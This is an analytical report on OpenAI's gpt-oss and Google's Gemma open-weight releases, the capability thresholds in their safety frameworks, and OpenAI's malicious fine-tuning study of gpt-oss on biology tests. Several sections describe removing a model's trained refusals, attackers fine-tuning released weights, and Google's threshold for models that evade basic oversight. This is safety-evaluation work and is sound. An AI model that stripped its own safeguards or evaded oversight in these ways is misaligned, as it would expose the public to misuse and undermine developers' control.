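# Open-Weight Releases Justified by Below-Threshold Safety Assessments: gpt-oss and Gemma

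## Open weights, safety frameworks and the argument for release

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Most of the strongest language models are not open-weight. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, for example, are available only through services that the companies control. But OpenAI and Google, which both have published policies on dangerous AI capabilities, have also released the weights of some of their models. OpenAI released two models called gpt-oss in August 2025, and Google has been releasing models in its Gemma family since February 2024. OpenAI defended its release on the grounds that the models had tested below the level its own policy treats as dangerous, and that comparable models were already public.

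### What someone with the weights can do

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and calculates how likely each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary is to come next. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine the result, and they start out more or less random. During training, a program repeatedly compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts the weights until the predictions are good. The finished weights are saved in a file. The larger gpt-oss model has 117 billion parameters, and anyone with the file needs only a suitable computer and free software to run it.

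In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) reserves the term "open source" for releases that include the training data and code as well as the weights. Few developers release that much. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided the information about training data required by the standard definition of open source AI. The distinction hardly matters for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run and modify the model.

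A customer of a hosted service sends in text and gets text back, on the company's terms. Someone who downloads a model can run it on their own machines, keep all their data on site, and pass modified copies on to others. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. All of this can be done without a data centre. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the larger model runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller one needs 16 gigabytes, which puts it within reach of a consumer laptop (Jackson, 2025, *OpenAI Launches GPT-OSS, Its First ‘Open’ AI Models Since 2019*). The smallest models in Google's *Gemma 4* announcement run offline on phones and on the Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer.

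### What the developer gives up

A chat model refuses harmful requests because its developer trained it to, and once the weights are public, other people can remove that behavior with more training. OpenAI did this to gpt-oss before release to see what an attacker might get, making versions that did not refuse requests in biology and cybersecurity. The company had also filtered some material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the training data. Filtering is harder to reverse because an attacker has to teach the model the missing knowledge, but it does not stop someone who can find that knowledge elsewhere. In the study behind the release, *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's researchers trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web during training.

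Hosted services have protections outside the model, such as filters that scan requests and answers, or the power to close an account. These protections do not come with the downloaded model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which describes the models and their testing, tells businesses that they may need to rebuild such protections themselves, but a person who wants the model for an attack has no reason to do so.

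The developer also cannot monitor how people use the model. According to OpenAI's help page for gpt-oss, the company does not receive the data people send to copies they host themselves, unless they choose to share it. The page offers a form for reporting content that breaks the rules. So OpenAI learns of misuse if a third party notices it, traces it to gpt-oss and reports it, whereas with ChatGPT the company can check its own records.

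A developer cannot recall weights once it has released them. If it discovers a problem in a hosted model, it can add a filter the same day or switch the model off, but it can do neither to a copy on someone else's disk. In the model card, OpenAI concedes that this is the main way the risks of open models differ from those of its other products. *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026) announced that Gemma downloads had passed one billion in August 2026, and a few months earlier Google had counted more than 100,000 modified versions. Google kept a right to restrict use under the terms of the first three generations, but that right gave it no way to delete copies.

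A safety assessment of an open-weight model has to hold for as long as anyone keeps a copy, including against training methods and software tools developed after the test. With a hosted model, the company can limit the damage from a mistaken assessment by correcting it once it notices.

### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that names dangerous capabilities and commits the developer to having certain protections in place if a model has them. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its own the Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. It sets two levels of concern, High and Critical. A model reaches High roughly when it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. Google's nearest equivalents to these levels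 are its Critical Capability Levels.

OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how this is meant to work for a closed model. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by requiring stronger safeguards, and launched the model two days after the announcement.

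That response depends on OpenAI running the model. If the weights are public, the company can recommend safeguards to downstream users but cannot enforce them, so a framework that says "release with protections" has little to offer. What remains is to argue that the model does not need the protections in the first place. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. The developer's safety framework names the level of capability at which a model becomes dangerous.
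2. Tests show that the model is below that level, even after someone has modified it to do harm.
3. Models of similar ability are already public.
4. So releasing the weights is acceptable.

The gpt-oss model card contains every part of the argument for release, although OpenAI does not set it out in numbered steps. The company first tested gpt-oss-120b as it stood and found it below the High threshold in all three categories. It then fine-tuned the model to be dangerous and tested it again, and its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that this version did not reach High either. Finally, OpenAI concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because on most of the tests at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss without any special training.

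Premises 2 and 3 go beyond what OpenAI measured, even if every result in the model card is correct. OpenAI ran the hostile fine-tuning for biology and cybersecurity but not for self-improvement, and the model card's question about the open frontier concerns only biology.

Premise 2 concerns absolute risk, the risk from the model's capabilities regardless of what else is available. If it holds, the release is acceptable by the framework's own standard even if no other open model exists. Premise 3 concerns marginal risk, the risk that one more release adds when such models are already available. It provides a fallback if the tests missed something and gpt-oss is more dangerous than it looked, because attackers could already have got much the same capabilities elsewhere. But the fallback is only as reliable as the comparison between models, and a comparison based on the same tests may miss the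 same dangers.

These frameworks deal with severe harm, and a model that falls well short of enabling it can still be useful for fraud or harassment. The last step of the argument, from "below the threshold" to "acceptable", therefore requires assuming either that these lesser harms are tolerable or that the benefits of release outweigh them. OpenAI discusses the benefits at length, but not as part of the safety assessment.

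Google's public reasoning is somewhat different. *Introducing Gemma 3* (Farabet and Warkentin, 2025) says that Google matches the intensity of its testing to a model's capabilities, and that thorough tests of stronger models often inform its view of weaker ones. In effect, this replaces part of premise 2 with the inference that if a stronger model is safe enough, so is a weaker one. Gemma 3 was good enough at science and mathematics that Google did test specifically whether it could help someone make harmful substances, and the tests indicated "a low risk level". The short safety paragraph in the Gemma 4 launch post gives no threshold or test result, but says that the models go through the same "infrastructure security protocols" as Google's closed ones.

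### The gpt-oss and Gemma releases

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025, its first open language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Both are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a fraction of the parameters are used for each token. The larger model uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters, and the smaller uses 3.6 billion of its 21 billion. OpenAI reported that the larger model performed close to o4-mini, a closed model it was selling at the time, on core reasoning tests. According to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*, the company announced the release in March, then postponed it indefinitely in July over security concerns.

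Google's Gemma family is older than gpt-oss and includes more models. Google released the first Gemma models in February 2024 and Gemma 2 that summer, in sizes of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Gemma 3 followed on 12 March 2025 in four sizes, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. Gemma 4, released in April 2026, included two small models for phones and similar devices, a mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion parameters, and a conventional model with 31 billion that ranked third among open models on Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) announced an additional, laptop-sized model on 3 June. Gemma 4 and gpt-oss both use the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows nearly any use.

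As of early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor Google has published the weights of a newer general-purpose model. OpenAI's only later open language models are the two described in its *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), which are versions of gpt-oss trained to label content according to a written policy. OpenAI's list of releases from July to early November 2026 includes many new closed models but no open ones. Google DeepMind's documentation site for the Gemma family, *Google Gemma Open Models*, still leads with Gemma 4. *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response* (Razzaq, 2026), published at the start of December, covers the newest addition, a specialised model built on Gemma 4 that predicts how cells react to drugs.

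Other developers' open models are now well ahead of gpt-oss and Gemma. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared open and closed models on a common index on 3 December 2026. The leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a score that the best closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The strongest American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. So gpt-oss and Gemma are no longer the most potentially dangerous open models, if they ever were. They are of interest because their developers tied the release to a safety assessment.

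### Why the companies wanted to publish

OpenAI first explained the release as a response to demand. In April 2025 its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said that start-ups and developers wanted to customise models, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). At the launch the company added that open models lower barriers for emerging markets and smaller organisations, and that researchers could use gpt-oss to study how to monitor a model's written reasoning. The chief executive, Sam Altman, also gave a political reason, saying he was excited for the world to build on open AI "created in the United States, based on democratic values" (quoted in Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*).

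Goldman also thought the release was clearly a response to competition, after the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025 and other Chinese developers followed. The timing fits, since Altman made his much-quoted remark that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open models that same month. In the full remark, which Willison preserved, Altman gave this as a personal view, said that not everyone at OpenAI shared it, and added that a new open-source strategy was not the company's highest priority.

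Google's stated reasons are similar but put less weight on geopolitics. With Gemma 3, the company spoke of making useful AI accessible. With Gemma 4, it emphasised flexibility for developers and "digital sovereignty", meaning customers' control over their own data, infrastructure and models. The Gemma 4 post also invites developers who outgrow their own hardware to move to Google Cloud, so the free models also bring in paying customers.

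Both companies wanted to release their weights for commercial and political reasons unrelated to thresholds, and they used the safety assessment to determine whether they could. A constraint should work this way, but this arrangement also means that the assessors knew which answer their employer wanted.

For gpt-oss, OpenAI set the danger threshold, designed the hostile fine-tuning, ran most of the tests and had its own advisory group judge the results. Three independent expert groups reviewed the method, and OpenAI adopted many of their recommendations, but the company kept the decision to release. This process can be read as conditional openness, under which a developer publishes weights only while a model is below a danger threshold, or as a developer approving its own product. The two would look much the same from outside whenever the decision is to release. Telling them apart takes tests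 that a model could realistically have failed, reviewers with some power to object, and ideally a case in which the threshold stopped a release that the company wanted to make. Anthropic has its own safety framework but keeps the weights of all its models closed, so it has never had to show any of this for an open model.

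## What OpenAI's and Google's capability thresholds say

What a below-threshold finding means depends on how the threshold is defined. The rules for gpt-oss came from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), whose second version is dated 15 April 2025. The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, is dated 17 April 2026, the same month as Gemma 4.

### The definitions

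OpenAI sets thresholds only for capabilities that could lead to severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A capability is High if it significantly increases existing routes to such harm, and Critical if it poses a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) repeats the Critical definition for cybersecurity almost word for word, so OpenAI was still using that definition in August 2026.

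Google sets its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) by identifying the main foreseeable ways in which a model could cause severe harm, then the minimum capabilities a model would need to do so. It does not quantify "severe". The table paraphrases the definitions in the three areas that both companies cover.

| Area | OpenAI: High | OpenAI: Critical | Google: CCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, when connected to equipment, makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale (also covers radiological and nuclear weapons) |
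| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the search for useful flaws and their exploitation | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
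| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Acceleration: people have used it to speed up AI progress well beyond historical rates. Automation: it can do the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost |

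In biology, OpenAI and Google both compare the model with a world that has no modern language models. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, and Google specifies in a footnote that its baseline excludes generative AI. If the baseline included other AI models, every open-weight release would raise it, and the next model of the same ability would appear to add nothing. The OpenAI and Google thresholds instead measure absolute risk, so the availability of other open models does not by itself move a new model below them. Meta does count existing AI in its baseline, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

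The definitions differ in what an evaluator has to show. OpenAI's describes a novice creating a known threat, but doesn't specify how much help is "meaningful". Google's misuse thresholds depend on expected harm, the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. To apply them, Google must estimate how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed, and testing a model cannot determine either number.

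In April 2025 OpenAI made nuclear and radiological weapons a "research category", an area it studies without setting thresholds. It reasoned that the expertise needed to build a working nuclear weapon is classified, that fissile material is hard to get, and that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. It also dropped persuasion from its framework, while Google has an exploratory CCL for harmful manipulation.

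Google's acceleration threshold for AI research is unusual because it covers acceleration that has already happened, which Google can look for in its own progress. Google argues that outsiders are unlikely to put more effort into AI research than it does. This is a sensible way to judge a model that Google's researchers use every day, but it is little help in judging a smaller model that Google publishes for other people.

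### Tracked levels and alert thresholds

Version 3.1 introduced tracked capability levels (TCLs), which are lower than CCLs and concern harm that is "significant but not severe". There are two, and neither covers cybersecurity. A model reaches the CBRN level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks of that severity. It reaches the stealth and situational awareness level if it can learn enough about its setting, and evade basic oversight well enough, that Google cannot rule out that it would undermine human control.

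Google automatically treats a model as acceptable for release only if it has reached neither a tracked level nor a CCL. Version 3.1 therefore lowered the point at which a release needs further justification for biological and chemical weapons. In 2025, by contrast, OpenAI's second framework dropped the Low and Medium levels of the first and kept only High and Critical. OpenAI said the dropped levels had played no operational part in its work. The critique *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* replied that they had been useful for comparing how dangerous different models were. Without them, "below High" covers everything from a harmless model to one that narrowly misses the threshold. OpenAI cannot fix an open model after release, so the model's distance from the threshold is the only safety margin.

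Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL to catch models that might reach the CCL before its next assessment. When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google analyses how close the model is to the CCL and draws up a response plan, which usually means adding protections. But if the risk is still acceptable and the CCL is still distant, the plan may be to update the alert threshold. In version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025), the plan for a model far from the CCL might instead have added further assessments.

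This buffer suits a company that tests its models at regular intervals and controls them between tests. An open release needs a margin for everything people may later do with the model, and Google does not describe an alert threshold with such a margin.

### From a test score to a decision

No company can ethically test whether a novice with a chatbot could build a biological weapon, so developers use proxy evaluations, which are harmless tests whose scores stand in for the dangerous ability. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers. For each test, it sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that suggests the model may have reached High or Critical. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders. The group can determine whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory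 study or testing by outside experts. The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision, and can do so without the group. The board can reverse that decision.

Google's process is similar but less specific. Its "early warning evaluations" measure how close a model is to a CCL, and its alert thresholds may draw on expert opinion as well as scores. An "appropriate governance function", which Google does not name, decides whether the risk remaining after protections is acceptable. Google says its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

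A test might ask a model to troubleshoot laboratory procedures and set the indicative threshold at the 80th-percentile expert score, which is higher than the scores of about four in five of the experts tested. OpenAI used a threshold of this kind in its biology tests of gpt-oss. A lower score means that the tested version of the model, with the tools it had, did worse than a very good expert on those questions.

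The conclusion that the model is below High requires two more assumptions. The first is that a model has to match a very good expert before it gives a novice meaningful help. This is doubtful, since an average expert could help a novice a good deal. The second is that nobody will get much better performance out of the model. OpenAI does not assume this in general, and writes that it treats any one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

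A score above the mark does not show that a model has reached a capability threshold either, because answering written questions is easier than carrying out the work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* makes this point about some of its evaluations, which can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but cannot establish that it has. When a model does well on such a test, the decision depends on other evidence and on the judgement of the Safety Advisory Group.

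A model that really is below High may still be unsafe, because the threshold concerns harm to thousands of people and does not cover a model that helps someone kill twenty. In May 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European law. This framework counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage as a severe harm. But the upper two of its three capability tiers for biology and chemistry use the same definitions as High and Critical, so OpenAI adopted a much lower figure for harm without lowering the level of capability that triggers those tiers. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework was still "the foundation" of its approach.

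Being below the indicative threshold, being below the High threshold and being safe are three different claims, and each needs more evidence than the one before.

Who bears the burden of proof also matters. In August 2026 OpenAI began tightening its controls on Astra because it could not rule out that the model was Critical, more than three weeks before it concluded that the model was. OpenAI says in the *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has done this "out of an abundance of caution". The Preparedness Framework does not require it. If the automated tests stay below their indicative thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model is below High. Because nobody can recall released weights, their developer should meet the stricter standard and be able to rule out the dangerous capability, rather than rely on an absence of evidence for it.

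### One model, several verdicts

Whether a model reaches a threshold can depend on how the threshold is worded. Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, divided the CBRN requirements in developers' frameworks into separate criteria and checked which companies had adopted each. They found that OpenAI's framework explicitly defines a novice but only partly includes a requirement for expert-level instruction, because it refers to access to expert knowledge, not the quality of the teaching. They found no requirement for interactive scientific instruction in Google's framework. Only Amazon's threshold explicitly required that a model enable people to produce and deploy a CBRN weapon reliably.

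The criteria closely follow the wording of Amazon's own framework, so it is unsurprising that Amazon did well. But the point about reliability is a good one, because neither OpenAI nor Google specifies how often a novice has to succeed. If a model would enable one determined novice in a hundred to make a weapon, two reasonable evaluators could disagree on whether it meets the High threshold.

The researchers then applied their criteria to an unreleased model. More than 500 non-experts wrote plans for attacks in the four CBRN areas, some with the model's help and others with only internet search. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with. To count as "material uplift", the improvement had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale on at least one measure of plan quality. It had to appear both for people who used the model from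 the start and for people who used it to revise a plan they had already written.

The model met the standard of material uplift only for radiological weapons, but it exceeded the threshold for expert-level instruction, 10% of sampled conversations, in all four areas. Specialists rated its instruction as equal to an expert's or better in 19% of cases in biology and 69% in chemistry. A company would therefore have judged the model dangerous in biology if its threshold were expert-level instruction, but not if it were material uplift. OpenAI has no threshold for radiological weapons, although they fall within Google's CBRN category.

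These plans existed only on paper, and nobody can know how many would have worked. The developer trained the model further to address the radiological problem and updated the system that filters its inputs and outputs. When the study was repeated, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. If the model had been released with open weights, the filter would not have come with them, and users could have undone the added training by training the model further themselves.

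### What the frameworks provide for open weights

OpenAI mentions releasing weights in three places. It says evaluators should match the access that attackers will have, for example by "doing finetuning if the weights will be released", which is the basis for the hostile fine-tuning of gpt-oss. It also lists "releasing weights" among the changes that can lead it to reassess an existing model. In a table of possible safeguards, it includes the release of weights among the kinds of access it could vary by user, depending on how much it trusts them.

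There is no clause forbidding OpenAI to publish the weights of a High model. The prohibition has to come from the safeguards. Before releasing a model that is High in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI requires protections against misuse, which it groups under three headings:

- Robustness: the model refuses dangerous requests and resists attempts to trick it, or lacks the dangerous knowledge because OpenAI filtered its training data.
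- Usage monitoring: OpenAI scans requests and answers, investigates suspicious users and closes their accounts.
- Trust-based access: OpenAI gives the capability only to people it has reason to trust.

Of these safeguards, only filtering the training data still offers useful protection after a model's weights are published. Monitoring and trust-based access require a company to control access to the model, and users can train the model to stop refusing requests.

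OpenAI also requires security controls for High models, including strict limits on who can reach sensitive systems, strong authentication and continuous monitoring. Protecting a model's weights from theft is pointless once anyone can download them. For AI self-improvement, these controls are the only safeguard OpenAI prescribes at the High level, so publishing the weights would leave no prescribed safeguard in place. Crossing High should therefore rule out an open release, unless OpenAI could show that filtering the data was enough on its own.

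Google says more directly that releasing the weights may allow people to remove "any safeguards trained into or deployed with the model" and so reach its critical capabilities. For models at its critical capability levels (CCLs) for CBRN, cyber and manipulation, it recommends a security level designed to keep out insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, and it recommends higher levels for its CCLs in AI research. But Google may accept weaker security if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks".

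Google sets two conditions for a model that has reached a misuse threshold, one on security and one on deployment, and the exception applies only to security. The model must still have protections that reduce the remaining risk of harm to an acceptable level. In judging this, Google may consider what other public models can do. If they are similarly capable and have few protections, it reasons, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Together, the two provisions give Google a way to publish a model that is over a CCL. Google gives no method for weighing the benefits against the risks and does not commit to publishing the result of that assessment.

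Google's version 3.0 already included the exception, in a list of conditions introduced with "for example". Version 3.1 dropped those words, so the conditions now read as requirements. It also extended the exception to the new tracked levels.

Google's framework may not cover Gemma at all. Google defines a frontier model as one whose general capabilities "near or exceed those of other Google models", so an open model well behind the company's best closed ones may not qualify. Google says it may run a lighter check on such models to see whether they need a full assessment, but it does not commit to doing so. The framework also does not mention testing a version fine-tuned to be dangerous before publishing a model, although it says Google's tests use suitable tools and "other augmentations".

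### When another developer goes first

The 2025 revision of the Preparedness Framework added a section on marginal risk. If another company releases a model that is High or Critical in some area without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements in that area. OpenAI's reason is that such a release could raise risk in the world so much that its own safeguards would achieve less. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. The change must also not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly, and its safeguards must remain "more protective" than the other developer's. The last condition is meant to avoid what OpenAI calls "a race to the bottom on safety".

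OpenAI did not need this section for gpt-oss, because it found the model below High. The section would be hard to use for an open-weight model anyway. If the other company offers its dangerous model only as a hosted service, even a poorly monitored one, publishing weights would be less protective. If the other company has published weights too, OpenAI could be more protective only through protections inside the model, such as filtered training data.

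But the Safety Advisory Group can also take other companies' models into account in ordinary decisions, where the three conditions do not apply. "Baseline risk from other deployments" is one of the factors it considers when judging whether safeguards are sufficient.

Google's provision on other public models does not require Google to announce when it uses the provision or to stay ahead of competitors. Google justifies this flexibility by arguing that its recommended security levels will work only if the whole field adopts them. One company does gain little by restricting a capability that anyone can download, but each release can then serve as the reason for the next. Two developers with this rule could take turns publishing slightly more capable models, and the marginal risk would look low at every step.

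The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that OpenAI did not specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". It also expressed moderate concern about the thresholds, especially the one for cybersecurity. For an open release, the thresholds are the more serious concern because there are few safeguards.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI promised to revise the framework again, so that it covers training as well as deployment and relies on monitoring, alignment (making models behave as intended) and security. Of these, only alignment is a property of the weights themselves, and hostile fine-tuning is meant to remove it.

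## Testing a hostile fine-tune of gpt-oss: biology

OpenAI based its finding that gpt-oss is below High in biology largely on *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, a study its own researchers released with the model. They trained gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as they could make it, a method they call malicious fine-tuning (MFT), and compared the result with other models and human experts. Biology mattered most because OpenAI was already treating one of its closed models as High in that area, while it considered all its models well below High in cybersecurity and self-improvement.

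### Why OpenAI tested a modified model

Developers of earlier open models, including Google with the first Gemma and Meta with Llama 3, estimated the potential for harm by reporting how often a model refused unsafe requests. OpenAI's researchers argued that this approach has a key flaw, because it measures the model as released and a determined attacker will modify it first.

In OpenAI's tests, the released gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI trained the refusals away, the model scored above 60%. Testing only the released version would not have shown how well the model can answer such questions.

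In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues measured the same effect in two other families of open models, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, at sizes from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. Removing the safeguards substantially increased the models' dangerous biochemical and cyber capabilities, and the increase was greater in larger models. So refusal rates are a worse guide to the danger of larger open models.

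### The assumed attacker

OpenAI assumed an attacker who is technically skilled, knows machine learning, can collect specialist data on harmful subjects, and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. The attacker also has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. But they cannot train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, so they could benefit from its release.

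The computing budget alone would not rule out training such a model. According to OpenAI, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $4 million, also a seven-figure sum. The assumed attacker mainly lacks the expertise and data to use the computing time as well as OpenAI did.

The High threshold in biology concerns novices, and no novice fits this description. OpenAI's researchers treated the difference as a safety margin, because some of their training data took more expertise to assemble than a novice would have. That is reasonable for a novice working alone, but it doesn't help if a skilled group trains the model and puts it online, where a novice can download it.

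The threat model also leaves out people with more resources. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and reviewed OpenAI's method as an outside party, gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the weights. An attacker could start from that model instead of the original. METR notes that OpenAI would have considered this case out of scope. The case is plausible because people often publish modified versions of open models, and most of them have no interest in weapons.

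### Removing refusals and training for biology

OpenAI first gave the model an extra round of reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. With a little tuning, the refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI calls a model trained this way "helpful-only" and has made helpful-only versions of its closed models for testing.

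This was predictable, because researchers had already removed refusals from other open models with simpler training, and people had published "uncensored" versions of several. So the refusal training in gpt-oss protects only against casual misuse and misuse through someone else's service.

OpenAI then trained the model in biology, concentrating on web browsing because its earlier work had shown that web access substantially raises scores on biological risk tests. The training material combined public and in-house biology questions with laboratory protocols containing deliberate mistakes for the model to find. OpenAI added the protocols because early experiments showed that the model was furthest behind human experts at finding such mistakes.

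The researchers used the same reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. Few attackers in 2025 would have had a system as good. They ran gpt-oss at its highest reasoning setting. Because gpt-oss had gone through extensive reinforcement learning before release, the researchers expected improvements in particular skills rather than a large change in overall ability. They published only an outline of the procedure and kept the modified models private.

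### The tests and their human baselines

OpenAI used four main tests of its own. All are proxy evaluations, and only Gryphon Free Response asks directly about creating biological threats.

- ProtocolQA has 108 short-answer questions on published laboratory protocols. Each question introduces a serious mistake, describes how the experiment then turned out, and asks how to fix the procedure. OpenAI gave the test to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. The median score was 42%, and OpenAI's main baseline is 54%.
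- TroubleshootingBench is a similar test that OpenAI built for this study, using protocols that are not online. Scientists wrote down 52 protocols they had used themselves and composed three questions about each. Twelve experts with PhDs then answered one question per protocol. The 80th-percentile score was 36.4%.
- Tacit Knowledge is a multiple-choice test of things people usually learn by working in a field, such as why a certain procedure tends to fail. The 80th-percentile expert scored 63%. Taking the experts' most common answer to each question gives a score of 80%, which OpenAI calls the consensus baseline.
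- Gryphon Free Response asks for long answers about the five stages of creating a biological threat, from the idea to the release. OpenAI wrote the questions with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific, and a language model grades the answers against detailed rubrics. The approximate expert baseline is 20%.

These baselines differ in kind, and the choice of baseline can decide whether a model passes. In the model card, OpenAI reports that every model it tested beat 63% on Tacit Knowledge and that none beat 80%. In the study, OpenAI describes the 54% baseline on ProtocolQA as the 80th-percentile score, but in the model card it describes the same figure as the consensus score.

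OpenAI has not published which baselines a model must exceed to count as High. METR asked for the criteria, and OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" but did not share them. So outsiders can compare gpt-oss's scores with those of experts and other models, but cannot check whether they fall below OpenAI's thresholds.

### Scores before and after training

A third-party summary of *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* lists the scores below, in per cent. The comparison model is o3, a strong closed reasoning model that OpenAI had judged below High. OpenAI tested a helpful-only version of o3 that could browse the web.

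| Test | gpt-oss as released | Refusals removed | Refusals removed, with browsing | Browsing and biology training | o3 | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 63 (80th percentile), 80 (consensus) |
| Gryphon Free Response | 0.0 | 62.5 | 66.9 | 71.5 | 72.0 | about 20 |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 22.5 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 42 (median), 54 (main baseline) |
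| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 36.4 (80th percentile) |

The fully trained gpt-oss was about level with o3 on Tacit Knowledge and Gryphon Free Response. OpenAI's researchers write that it was one point ahead of o3 on Tacit Knowledge, but in the summary's figures it is one point behind. The model was well behind o3 and the experts on the two protocol-debugging tests.

Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding web access, as the researchers observe. The specialised biology training added less than half a point on Tacit Knowledge, about one point on TroubleshootingBench, and between two and five points on the other two tests. gpt-oss may already have been close to its limit, since even OpenAI could not push it much further, or the specialised training may not have been very good. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

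In either case, the expensive part of the attack mattered least. The released gpt-oss can already use a browsing tool, and removing its refusals takes far less than a seven-figure budget. An ordinary attacker could therefore get most of the ability that OpenAI measured.

On Gryphon Free Response, the fine-tuned model scored more than three times the expert baseline. This result counts against a below-High finding because the test is the one closest to the actual danger. The comparison may overstate the model's ability, since a rubric rewards covering many points and language models write long, thorough answers. OpenAI also has a substantive reason to give the debugging tests more weight. A novice's experiments will go wrong, and a model that cannot work out why is of limited use, however well it describes the plan.

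But this means the finding depends heavily on protocol debugging. METR made the same point about o3, which had beaten the expert baselines on all four of OpenAI's earlier biology tests except ProtocolQA. One outside reviewer recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that it detected something the other tests did not.

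The evidence from ProtocolQA is fairly strong. The fine-tuned model scored 14 points below the median expert and would have needed about 28 more correct answers out of 108 to reach 54%. The TroubleshootingBench result is closer than it looks from the percentages. OpenAI compared models with experts on 52 questions, so the gap between 25.7% and 36.4% is between five and six questions. With only 12 experts, the 80th percentile is also roughly the third-best score, and another dozen scientists might have produced a noticeably different figure.

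OpenAI also checked whether using more computing power to answer questions would help. It had many copies of the model answer the Tacit Knowledge questions independently and took the most common answer, but this did not raise the score. OpenAI did not publish the same check for the other three biology tests, including the two debugging tests that mattered most.

### SecureBio's tests

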